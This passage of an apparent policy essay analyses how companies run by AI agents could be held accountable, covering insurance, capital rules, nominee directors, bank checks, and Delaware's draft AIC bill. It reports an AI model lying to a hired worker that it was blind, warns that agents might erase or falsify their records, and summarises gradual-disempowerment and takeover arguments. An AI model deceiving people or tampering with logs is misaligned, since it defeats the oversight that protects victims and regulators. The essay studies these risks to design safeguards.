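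This works only if the insurer can tell the two firms apart. Otherwise it has to charge both the same, and neither has a reason to buy the better wiring. An inspector can examine a heater, but an agent is harder to assess because its behaviour may change whenever its developer updates the model. Insurers could require logs, spending limits and a human who can be reached by phone and can stop the agent. The insurer would then check the firm much as a bank does, but it could lose its own money if it checked badly.

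A minimum capital rule is simpler, because the company only has to keep enough money of its own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) recommends requiring some financial security for potential harm, and Delaware's draft law includes a capital requirement. The right amount is hard to set. Germany requires €25,000 for an ordinary limited company, which is far too little to affect the decision about the wiring. The company in the example would need about $3.3 million to have a reason to take care, and $10 million to compensate everyone. Requiring that much would also keep out small companies that pose little danger. The capital would have to stay in the company, since an agent could otherwise spend it the day after registration.

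Insurance can cover large losses without locking up so much money, but many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professionals.

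Such a clause would affect an ordinary retailer only when AI played a part in the harm. The heater firm might lose nearly all of its cover, because generative AI chooses the wiring, the factory and the wording of the safety leaflet. Insurers also have reason to be cautious about individual agents that seem safe, because if thousands of companies rely on the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

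Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both assess a system before insuring it. Their customers are mostly businesses with staff who can answer questions, and it is unclear whether either would insure a company with no staff.

If insurance became compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, agent-only firms could not trade legally. A legislature might want that result, but somebody would have to enforce it. About one in seven American drivers has no insurance, even though cars have number plates and police can stop them. Payment processors could enforce the requirement by asking for a certificate of insurance before handling a company's card payments.

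## How the controls could weaken while the rules stay in force

A law can require the heater firm to name a director, pass a bank's checks and carry insurance, and still lose most of its effect without anyone repealing it. The director may know nothing about heaters. The bank's check may consist of one program reading another's output, and the state that registered the firm may depend too heavily on the firm's taxes to punish it.

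### People paid to be the accountable human

The dock worker is invented, but many real people do what he does. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) examined 106 cases in which someone had hidden who owned a company or its assets. (The Egmont Group is a network of government units that analyse reports of suspicious payments.) A large majority of the cases involved nominees, especially informal ones such as a spouse, a child or a business associate. Most countries allow nominees, and because the report covers only concealment cases, it cannot show how often honest companies use them.

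Some professional nominees serve hundreds of companies. A 2012 press investigation, described in SCMP's *Revealed*, linked 28 nominee directors to more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each.

Recent cases from Singapore show how little a nominee director might do. Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, much as Knobel proposes for companies run by AI. Zheng, who ran a corporate secretarial business, met this requirement for foreign clients by registering himself as their director. When he had too many clients, he hired Er Beng Hwa, who drew a monthly salary and became a director of 186 companies, according to Legal Wires. Zheng told Er that he only had to sign the documents, not run the companies or check their bank transactions, according to Rajah & Tann's *Custodial Sentence for Breach of Statutory Directors Duties* (2025). Fraudsters took money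 from foreign firms and moved it through the accounts of two companies that were clients of Zheng's business.

Er does better than the dock worker on three of the five tests, because he used his own name, lived within reach of a Singapore court and could go to prison there. But he did not know what the companies were doing. Spending one hour a month on each would have taken 186 hours, more than a full-time job. He had the legal power to act as their director, but no reason to use it until somebody told him about the fraud. A company can therefore comply with a rule requiring a local director even if that director does not supervise it.

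An AI agent could probably recruit such people by itself. ACAMS Today describes an earlier case in which an AI model hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and falsely told the person that it was blind.

Punishing a nominee can also make a system look more accountable than it is. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents that were blamed on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

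Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers still attributed the accident mainly to human error.

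Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Unlike these operators, the dock worker has a title but no controls he could use. If a court jailed him after a fire, the public might feel that somebody had been held responsible. The agent could hire another nominee the next day, and perhaps nobody would look for the person who launched the agent.

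Singapore is trying to make nominee directors supervise their companies by raising the penalties for neglect. Its High Court has made prison the default punishment for nominee directors who fail to exercise reasonable diligence (Rahmat Lim, *Revised sentencing framework sets imprisonment as default punishment for nominee directors*). In November 2025, parliament raised the maximum fine for negligent directors from S$5,000 to S$20,000 and let courts add a prison term (Kaizen CPA, *Singapore Company Directors to Face Heavier Penalties*, 2025).

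Singapore's courts also punish those who supply nominees. Singapore Police Force's *Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (2025) reports 10-month sentences for two people who had helped nominees neglect their duties. Their business had set up 109 companies, according to The Business Times' *Jail for ex-directors of corporate service provider who incorporated 109 firms*. Punishing suppliers is probably more useful than punishing nominees, because a supplier serves many companies and would be harder for an AI agent to replace.

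The easiest warning sign to look for is one name on a great many companies. Registers do not always make this obvious. The British register lists nominees as directors without distinguishing them from any others, according to *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, guidance from the British tax authority. Britain now requires directors to verify their identities. *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions* (Young, 2026) reports that a London court fined three directors in September 2026, in the first prosecutions over the new duty. Verification does not stop a person from acting as a nominee, but it lets officials reliably count the companies under that person's name.

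The FATF now expects countries to stop criminals from misusing nominees, and suggests doing so through transparency, licensing or prohibition (Chambers, *Transparency, licensing or prohibition*). Transparency would work best with a low limit on directorships. India already limits a person to 20 companies. Under that limit, Er's 186 companies would have needed at least ten directors, each with few enough companies to read their accounts. An agent could still pay ten people, but that would cost more and create ten potential witnesses.

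### Software that checks other software

A bank's identity check loses much of its value if no human is involved on either the customer's side or the bank's. Meow's service is already close to this, though the founder still has to appear on camera and the bank runs its own checks.

Financial firms are automating more of their work. A late-2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that more than half of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, though very few were fully autonomous. Less than 18 months later, the accounting firm KPMG found that 47 percent of financial institutions were testing AI agents. The advocacy group Better Markets cites both surveys in a 2026 article. Neither figure is specific to identity checks, and a bank testing an agent may not have let it approve customers.

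In April 2026, American banking regulators updated their guidance on the risks of banks' models for the first time in 15 years. According to Better Markets, they left out generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving", and promised to ask for public comments later. For now, banks have to decide for themselves how much checking to hand over to AI.

A bank can have a good reason to remove the human. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which a decision passes through several reviewers, each of whom may correct an error or introduce a new one. The final decision should go to the reviewer with the highest ratio between the chance of correcting an error and the chance of introducing one. A bank employee who corrects 60 percent of wrong decisions but spoils 5 percent of right ones has a ratio of 12. Software that corrects 80 percent and spoils 2 percent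 has a ratio of 40, so the bank should let it overrule the employee. This calculation covers only accuracy, not the value of having someone who can explain the decision in court.

Businesses that use the same software may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a payment processor and then a bank check 10,000 false applications, and each check on its own would miss 5 percent of them. If the mistakes are independent, 25 applications get through both checks. If both businesses use the same AI model and it misses the same cases, 500 get through. Shared mistakes are plausible because, in the British survey, the three largest model providers supplied more than 40 percent of the models that financial firms used.

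A low number of complaints would not prove that the software works well. Better Markets describes a lawsuit by families who allege that the insurer UnitedHealth denied care to elderly patients with an AI model it knew was wrong 90 percent of the time. According to the complaint, the company counted on patients lacking the knowledge or resources to appeal. A bank whose software wrongly accepts the heater firm will receive even fewer complaints, since the firm has no reason to object.

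Supervisors can get better evidence by testing banks themselves. A regulator could use the method of *Global Shell Games* and send banks applications from invented agent-only firms. A rising share of accepted applications would be an early sign that the controls are weakening. Each bank could also name an employee who answers for the results, as long as that person has the power to turn the software off. Without that power, the employee would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent.

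### More payments than people can read

A bank that keeps its human reviewers may still give them more work than they can do. Suppose a bank has 1,000 business customers that each make 40 payments a day. Its software flags 1 percent of the payments as suspicious, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each one, so the reviews take 100 hours a day. The bank has 20 reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on this work, or 120 hours in total. The customers then hand their purchasing to AI agents, which replace each large order with many small ones and make 100 times as many payments. If the software still flags 1 percent of them, the reviews would take 10,000 hours a day.

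| | Before the agents | After the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per day | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Flagged payments per day | 400 | 40,000 |
| Hours needed to review them | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 17 | 1,667 |
| Time 20 reviewers have for each | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |

A bank is unlikely to hire 1,650 more people to look at small payments. It could instead let reviewers click through an alert every 11 seconds, or change the software to flag only one payment in about 8,300 instead of one in 100. Either way, the bank could still truthfully tell its regulator that a human reviews every flagged payment.

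The tiny payments on x402 already resemble what the second column describes. Their total value is too small for this to matter much yet, but the same pattern in ordinary bank transfers would be a serious problem.

Speed is a separate difficulty, because a reviewer cannot stop a payment that has already gone through. Better Markets notes that a human in the loop is useless if they have to veto a decision faster than they can read it. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day and asked to withdraw roughly another $100 billion the next morning, which together made up more than 80 percent of its deposits. If software had managed the depositors' cash, the same run might have taken seconds. The heater firm could empty its account just as quickly after the fire, long before the neighbour's lawyer reached a judge.

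Stock exchanges faced a similar problem in 2010, when automated selling helped erase about $1 trillion in value within minutes. They responded by strengthening the circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast. A bank could likewise pause a company's payments when the daily total reached several times the usual amount, and wait for a verified human to explain. Software could stop the payments in time, which would give the human as long as they needed to decide what to do.

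Reviewers could also read a random sample of payments instead of trying to review them all. If 1 percent of a company's payments are improper, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the company made 40,000 payments or 4 million. Sampling would usually miss a single fraudulent transfer among 100,000, so the bank would still need limits on large payments. A supervisor could check whether the bank's reviewers have enough time by looking at how many seconds they spend on each alert and how often they overrule the software. Reviewers who never overrule it may be approving its decisions without checking them.

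### Agent-only firms that trade mainly with each other

Banks have less influence over companies that rarely need them. Companies can rely on banks less by making payments outside them or by cancelling debts against each other, a common and lawful practice called netting.

Suppose the heater firm owes a thermostat seller $200,000, the thermostat seller owes a software firm $190,000, and the software firm owes the heater firm $185,000. The debts total $575,000. After netting, the heater firm pays $10,000 to the thermostat seller and $5,000 to the software firm, so less than 3 percent of the trade passes through a bank. People rarely bother to net small debts among hundreds of businesses, but AI agents could do it every hour.

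If the firms rarely used courts either, they would need another way to deal with cheats. Hadfield and Koh explain that shared records of past behaviour can support cooperation, because traders can refuse to trade with anyone who has a bad record. They warn that AI agents might erase or falsify these records, and cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down when participants are long-lived and can manipulate their records. Reliable records would protect the thermostat seller from a customer that does not pay, but not the neighbour whose house burned down, because she does not trade with these firms and so cannot threaten to stop.

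Hadfield and Koh describe Ely and Szentes's model of an extreme version of such an economy. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply faster than the rest, and buyers cannot always tell them from machines that work as intended. In every stable outcome, the fast-multiplying machines take over, all economic activity goes into making machines, and people consume nothing.

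The result depends on strong assumptions, including that nobody outside the market steps in. Real trade between agents is far from this point, and most sellers on x402 have earned almost nothing. The heater firm also sells to people, most of whom will want to pay by card.

Tax authorities are well placed to notice a change because they can compare the sales a company reports with the money that passes through its bank accounts. A widening gap across many companies would suggest that they were settling more of their trade outside the banks. Governments could then require whoever runs a netting system to identify its members, as banks identify their customers. They could also require companies to pay taxes in ordinary money from a bank account in the company's name, so every taxpaying firm would have to use a bank at least once a year. Firms that paid no tax would avoid this requirement, but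 they would still need servers, electricity and buildings, and governments can find the suppliers.

### States that come to depend on the taxes

All these countermeasures depend on governments being willing to use them. States already have a reason to be lenient because they compete to charter companies, and a state that earned much of its income from agent-only firms would have a stronger reason.

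Suppose a state has a budget of $10 billion and collects $2 billion of it from companies run by AI agents, whose customers mostly live outside the state. A strict new rule would prevent $800 million of damage a year, but only $40 million of that within the state. If the rule drove away a quarter of the companies, the state would lose $500 million in revenue. The country as a whole would gain from the rule, but the state would have a strong financial reason to reject it. The companies could point this out to legislators, and their agents could write to every legislator at almost no cost.

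Ordinary businesses have already weakened controls in this way. Under FATF guidelines, countries should apply anti-money-laundering rules to lawyers, accountants and the businesses that form companies. FATF and Egmont Group reported that 17 percent of the jurisdictions in a comparative study imposed no such rules on any of these professions, in some cases because the professions had resisted them. Knobel worries that secrecy jurisdictions in need of cash may one day let AI agents form companies without any official name or address.

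A state's dependence on these companies would show up in its public accounts before it showed up in its laws. Useful warning signs would be changes in the share of state revenue that comes from companies without employees and in the number of investigators per thousand registered companies. The best protection is probably to let people outside the state enforce the rules. An Ohio court gains nothing from Delaware's registration fees, and 20 states sued over FinCEN's ownership register after the federal government had stopped enforcing it. Outside enforcement would work less well if every state depended on the same firms.

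### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote, choose what to buy and go to court. They also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
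2. AI systems that do this work better or more cheaply remove the need, so institutions can succeed while neglecting people.
3. Competition discourages anyone from holding back. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps slower human officials may fall behind its rivals.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and a culture made mostly by AI systems can change what people want from politics.
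5. People may eventually lose the means to reverse the process, even if they see it happening.

The argument does not require any AI system to plan a takeover or suddenly become more capable. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and would amount to an existential catastrophe.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, objects that people will still own the capital when they no longer earn wages. If AI systems are not paid, all income goes to the owners. If they are paid, competition among cheap copies may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything left. The notes therefore predict that a few people will hold most of the power, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend.

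This objection is stronger against the claim that people would lose their income than against the claim that they would lose control. Someone who owns a thousand agent-only firms through an investment fund can collect dividends from all of them without knowing that one sells dangerous heaters. Bayern's memberless LLC would have no owner to collect dividends.

According to the notes, a gradual problem also leaves time to respond, and people could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing power. One of the paper's authors replied, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The author's example was local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat, and the author was unsure whether smarter negotiators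 would make agreement easier or harder. The state with the $10 billion budget has the same problem, because a truthful adviser would confirm that the strict rule costs it money.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the paper leaves out politics. In his reading, its feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance to interrupt or reverse the trend, possibly before the technology arrives. The evidence so far partly supports him, since several large banks have blocked outside agents and California has sued OpenAI. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it can also fail, as complaints against the spam sellers often did.

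*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems act through their own companies, similarly argues that the remedies are political. Voters could keep AI out of critical sectors, or let such companies grow only if they have proved trustworthy. This assumes that governments will still do what voters want, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long legal protection could last. In the model, the survival of institutions depends on whether the losses they can impose on an AI system stay large compared with what the system can produce. Once people no longer have leverage, laws protect them only if another AI system enforces the laws or the AI system restrains itself. The heater firm is far from that point, because losing its bank account could put it out of business. Losing a bank account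 would do much less harm to a firm that bought and sold almost everything within a network of other agent-only firms.

### Complete records and cheaper supervision

AI could also make companies easier to supervise than they have ever been. Human managers settle many things by phone or in person, and later forget or lie about what they said. An agent-only firm does nearly everything through software, so it can keep a record of every message, price and payment. After the fire, an investigator might find exactly when the agent chose the cheap wiring and which alternatives it rejected.

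Other software could read these records. In the bank example, human reviewers would need 10,000 hours a day to check the flagged payments, which would cost $500,000 a day at $50 an hour. If an AI system could check each alert for 10 cents, all 40,000 would cost $4,000 a day. Quality might not suffer, since Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone produced better results than AI and humans together. But checking facts is easier than catching a company that is trying to hide something, so the experiment is only modest evidence about bank supervision.

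The human gatekeepers have also performed poorly. Most of the 106 cases that FATF and the Egmont Group studied involved professionals such as lawyers, accountants or company-formation agents, and the two bodies judged about half of these professionals to be complicit. Only four reported anything suspicious in the way the FATF requires. Software that compared company registers every night would probably have noticed a man with 186 directorships much sooner than these professionals did.

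These advantages depend on who keeps the records. If the heater firm stores its own logs, the agent can delete or rewrite them, and a summary like the one Luna wrote for its reader cannot replace them. Legislators could require the agent's provider to keep a copy that neither the agent nor the firm can change, and to give it to a court on request. This requirement would be much harder to enforce against a firm that is its own provider. A complete log might identify the person who launched the agent, but it would not give the dock worker the money to pay for the neighbour's house.

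## Draft laws for companies managed by AI: Delaware and Argentina

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would create a new kind of legal person, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. It would also create a temporary testing programme, known as a regulatory sandbox, and people could form AICs only within it. The agent would have to document every action it takes, and the company's owner would have to keep enough money in the company to cover its debts. In exchange, the owner would get protection from some lawsuits that ordinary parent companies have to fight.

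The project began with a joint resolution in 2025. The resolution only opened a path to a sandbox, which would need "actual legislation to become reality", according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). The state's AI Commission then formed a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan, while Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez set up her own group to work on the structure (*Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025*, 2025). The news site Spotlight Delaware identified the principal drafter as John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

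### How an AIC would work

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, and its manager must be an AI agent. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business until it appoints another, which it must do within 30 days.

To turn the heater firm into an AIC, the people behind it would first need another Delaware company, the parent, to apply to the sandbox and become the member. The parent must describe the risks to the public, explain how it would stop the agent in an emergency, and disclose any criminal convictions or enforcement actions involving its key personnel. It must also swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent.

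A committee with ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, normally decides on the application within 30 days. The other members include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, lawyers and AI specialists. The committee can exempt the parent from a state regulation or licensing rule if the agency that enforces it agrees. It cannot grant exemptions from criminal or consumer-protection law. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that he could not predict which exemptions companies would want. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", but he doubted that any company would try.

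The heater firm could not sell directly to households. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. The firm could still sell heaters to a hardware chain that resells them to households.

Before dealing with the chain, the firm would have to tell it:

- the parent's name, contact details and registration number
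- that the parent has a liability shield
- that Delaware does not endorse the product
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner
- how to complain to the Secretary of State or the Attorney General
- that any dispute must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court that sits without a jury

The chain would therefore know much more about the firm than the supplier in the earlier examples, who saw only a name and a card, though a household that bought a heater from the chain might learn none of this information.

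The firm must have "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, must keep to a published statement of purpose, and may not engage in banking. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months.

The Secretary of State can stop a test much sooner by suspending the parent and ordering the AIC dissolved. To do so, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that the parent is breaking the law or is about to, or that its conduct harms Delaware or its residents. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital or is acting outside its purpose.

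### What the agent is presumed to know

It is hard to prove what a company knew when no human made its decisions. Section 81-103 addresses this by presuming that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. In the earlier example of thermostats mispriced at $4 instead of $40, the buyer could hardly deny that it had reason to know of the mistake.

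This presumption is very broad. A language model trained on engineering textbooks can derive that thin wire overheats, even if it never considered the question while choosing a supplier. The company can presumably rebut the presumption with evidence, but the draft does not specify what would be enough.

The same section presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that "an ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably foresee. This would make careless wiring look like deliberate harm. Liability insurance commonly excludes damage that the policyholder expected or intended, so an insurer might cite the presumption as a reason not to pay for the victims' losses.

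The presumptions would probably help less in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors could have taken this to mean that the defendant had to disprove intent. A prosecutor who relied on Delaware's presumption would risk the same objection.

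None of this applies to the parent. To show what the parent knew, a claimant would need other evidence, such as the agent's logs and proof that someone at the parent had read them.

### What counts as enough capital

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which section 81-102 defines by five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for its business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
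- Its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
- Its cash and cash equivalents at least equal that minimum.

The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum and gives no figure. The amount matters because the company in the earlier wiring example needed about $3.3 million before liability gave it a reason to take care.

In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban wrote that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware. But the draft's definition of cash covers money, currency and bank balances, and its cash equivalents are short-term marketable securities, so stablecoins probably do not qualify as either. In practice, such a company would need an account with a bank or broker, and would have to pass the identity checks that a blockchain wallet avoids.

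Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $100,000. The heater firm has $600,000 in assets, including $250,000 in cash, and owes its suppliers $350,000. It needs assets of more than $450,000, so it passes.

But the draft also counts contingent liabilities, debts that depend on an uncertain event. If the wiring creates a 10 percent chance of a $2 million claim, an accountant might count that as a debt of $200,000. The firm would then need more than $650,000 and would fall short. The draft does not explain how to value such risks. The firm could not easily claim that it did not know about the danger, because the law would presume that it knew whatever its agent could work out.

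### One claim under the draft

A heater from the hardware chain now catches fire and destroys the neighbour's house, causing $400,000 of damage. She sues the AIC. The agent's signed records may help her, because they should show when it chose the wiring. She wins, and the AIC then owes $750,000 in total but has only $600,000.

She could try to collect the rest from the parent by four routes.

The first is to argue that the AIC was merely the parent's instrument, a common ground for veil piercing, or that it acted as the parent's agent. Section 81-303 blocks both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalized "at the time of the alleged action or omission", so the case could depend on which date applies. If the firm had enough capital in March, when the agent chose the wiring, but not in September, when it shipped the heaters, the neighbour would base her claim on the shipment. If the firm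 had too little capital on the relevant date, she could make the two arguments, but she would still have to prove them to hold the parent liable.

The second is to show misconduct for which the parent is liable however much capital the AIC has. One ground is that the parent used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include breaches the violator should have known about. Another is that the parent let the AIC do business that the parent knew, or should have known, fell outside the statement of purpose. If the statement mentioned only blankets, the parent would have trouble arguing that it could not have known about the heaters, because it has the right to read all the firm's records.

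The draft also preserves her right to sue the parent for its own carelessness, for example if it had switched off a safety check while setting up the agent.

The last route relies on the parent's duty to fund the firm. Section 81-402 requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. The firm would need more than $850,000 to cover its $750,000 of debts and the $100,000 minimum. Read literally, the draft would make the parent add just over $250,000, and the neighbour would recover her full $400,000.

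The parent would reply that section 81-303 frees it from the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The neighbour could answer that the section protects the parent only from debts it would owe "solely" because it is the member, and that the duty to fund is a separate obligation. If the parent won, the creditors would share the $600,000. The neighbour would get about $320,000 if the assets sold for their full value and all creditors ranked equally.

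This dispute matters far more after a large accident. If the fires did $10 million of damage, the neighbour's reading would cost the parent about $9.85 million, while the parent's reading would cost it nothing beyond what it had already invested. The draft also requires the AIC to reimburse its member for many costs of being sued as a member. The listed exceptions do not include failing to fund the AIC, so the parent might ask for its $250,000 back.

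The duty to fund is a good reason to doubt that the shield is as strong as its supporters suggest. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would provide the intended protection. Jenkins also asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. If courts adopted the neighbour's reading, an owner would be worse off with an AIC than with an ordinary LLC, whose members generally owe only what they agreed to put in. Legislators would probably clarify the point before passing the bill, and their choice would determine who pays for large accidents.

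Even if the neighbour's reading is correct, she can collect only what the parent has. The parent must prove when it applies that it has adequate capital, but the draft does not clearly require it to maintain that capital. If the parent went bankrupt, it would no longer be a member, and the AIC would dissolve. Dissolution would stop the firm from selling more heaters but would not compensate the neighbour for the house.

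### Which human is answerable

During the test period, no human could own an AIC directly, because section 8005 admits only entities to the sandbox and whoever enters the sandbox must be the AIC's member. The chapter on AICs does allow an individual to be a member, and several descriptions of the plan, including one by its supporters, present the member as "a person or an entity".

| Human | Role under the draft | What they could lose |
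|---|---|---|
| Contact person | Deals with the sandbox committee | Nothing specified |
| Member representative | Acts for the parent, receives legal papers and accepts the authority of Delaware's courts | Nothing specified |
| Staff of the registered agent, the firm's official address in Delaware | Keep an office open during business hours and forward legal papers | A court can bar them from this work |
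| Whoever signs the public filings | Affirms that they are accurate | Can face perjury charges, or damages for a statement they knew was false |
| People who run the parent | Must fund the AIC, be able to stop the agent and wind up the business | Depends on the parent's own legal form |

The member representative must be a human but has no duty to understand the business or supervise the AI agent. The firm's public certificate names the parent but not the representative, whose name and contact details go to the registered agent. A representative who only forwarded letters could satisfy the draft while failing most of the five tests of accountability.

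The people who run the parent are the best candidates. They have access to the agent's records and can dissolve the AIC at any time. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so the agent could not sue the factory unless the parent agreed. If the parent is an established company with a board and valuable assets, its managers could pass all five tests.

But the draft does not require the parent to have a human manager or to name its ultimate owners. The parent can be an LLC that another company owns, and an ordinary LLC's operating agreement might let software make its decisions. An AIC cannot own another AIC, and an AIC without a member dissolves, so Bayern's two routes to a company without humans would not work for AICs. They might still work for the parent, if it were one of two ordinary LLCs that owned each other.

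The committee would probably notice, because it must decide whether the applicant adequately understands its product and has a sufficient plan to monitor and terminate it. It can also ask for any further information. For now, this review by identifiable people ties the AIC to humans more strongly than anything in its own structure does.

That link may be temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez said she wants "to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" and into ordinary law if the tests go well. The committee's review and the oath about terminating the agent are in the sandbox chapter, so legislators would have to move them elsewhere to keep them. Without that chapter, an individual could also become a member. The dock worker could then own the heater firm directly and would be legally required to fund it, despite having no savings.

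### The case for the plan

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) sets out the main arguments for the bill. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds law and regulation into AI systems and leads the public-private partnership developing the plan. They argue that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge, and that a ban would not work. They say a legal identity would instead create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They expect that if such companies have no lawful way to operate in the United States, the business will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

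Their argument is strongest when the alternative is an agent with a wallet and no known operator, because an AIC has a named parent, some capital, an address for legal papers and a log. It is weaker when the alternative is an ordinary business that uses an agent, since that business can already be held liable. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake without any new kind of company. Callahan's claim that no clear party can currently be held accountable when agents cause trouble is therefore too broad.

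The heater firm's founder can already form an ordinary LLC, let an agent run it and have limited liability. An AIC would give claimants more protection, including the capital requirement and the presumptions about knowledge. But the draft would not forbid AI-run LLCs or require them to convert. A founder who wanted to keep little money and few records would stay with an LLC, so the sandbox would mostly attract careful companies. Their good results would be weak evidence of how less careful ones would behave.

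Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive for founders to accept the extra duties would be the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Patibanda-Sanchez, however, has said "We're not trying to shield liability", and describes the aim as defining where liability falls. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes her remark. It also reports that Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the leading state for company formation would be "irresponsible" to ignore AI-run companies.

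Delaware has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees from the more than 2 million companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company could be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, so 10,000 AICs would pay $10 million a year, about half a percent of what companies pay now. Delaware would not soon depend on this money, but Patibanda-Sanchez, who hopes for the revenue, would also chair the committee, choose two of its members and set the minimum capital.

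### Criticism from law professors and Congress

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the damage AI-run companies might do. David Hoffman, a contracts scholar, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

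Bruner's criticism applies especially to the draft's limited protection for people who have no dealings with the company. The application must describe risks to the public, but the committee is expressly required to ensure only that the plan protects counterparties. The hardware chain is a counterparty and can negotiate its own terms or refuse to buy, but the neighbour never had that choice, and the draft protects her only through the capital rules. Mandatory insurance for harm to strangers would help her, but the draft only permits an AIC to insure its member and others against liability connected with the member's role.

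Other critics object to the draft's secrecy. Quinn points out that it would exempt what companies submit to the committee, including their applications and periodic reports, from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Officials could share these records with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but not with journalists or customers. If ten hardware chains complained about overheating, an eleventh would have no right to see the complaints.

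The neighbour could still demand records from the firm once she sued. The parent has to keep them for only two years after it leaves the sandbox, but some claimants could have up to three years after a published notice of dissolution to file a claim, so the records might be gone before the last case reached court.

The draft also shields most of the committee's decisions from court review. Nobody could appeal its decision to admit a company or exempt it from a rule. A company suspended by the Secretary of State could appeal only to the committee, which she chairs. It could not then go to court under the state's administrative law, though it might still bring a constitutional claim. Limited review lets officials stop a dangerous agent quickly, but it also makes a bad decision to admit one harder to overturn. The Chief Justice's seat on the committee is a further problem because the Supreme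 Court could hear an appeal from the Court of Chancery about a company the Chief Justice had voted to admit.

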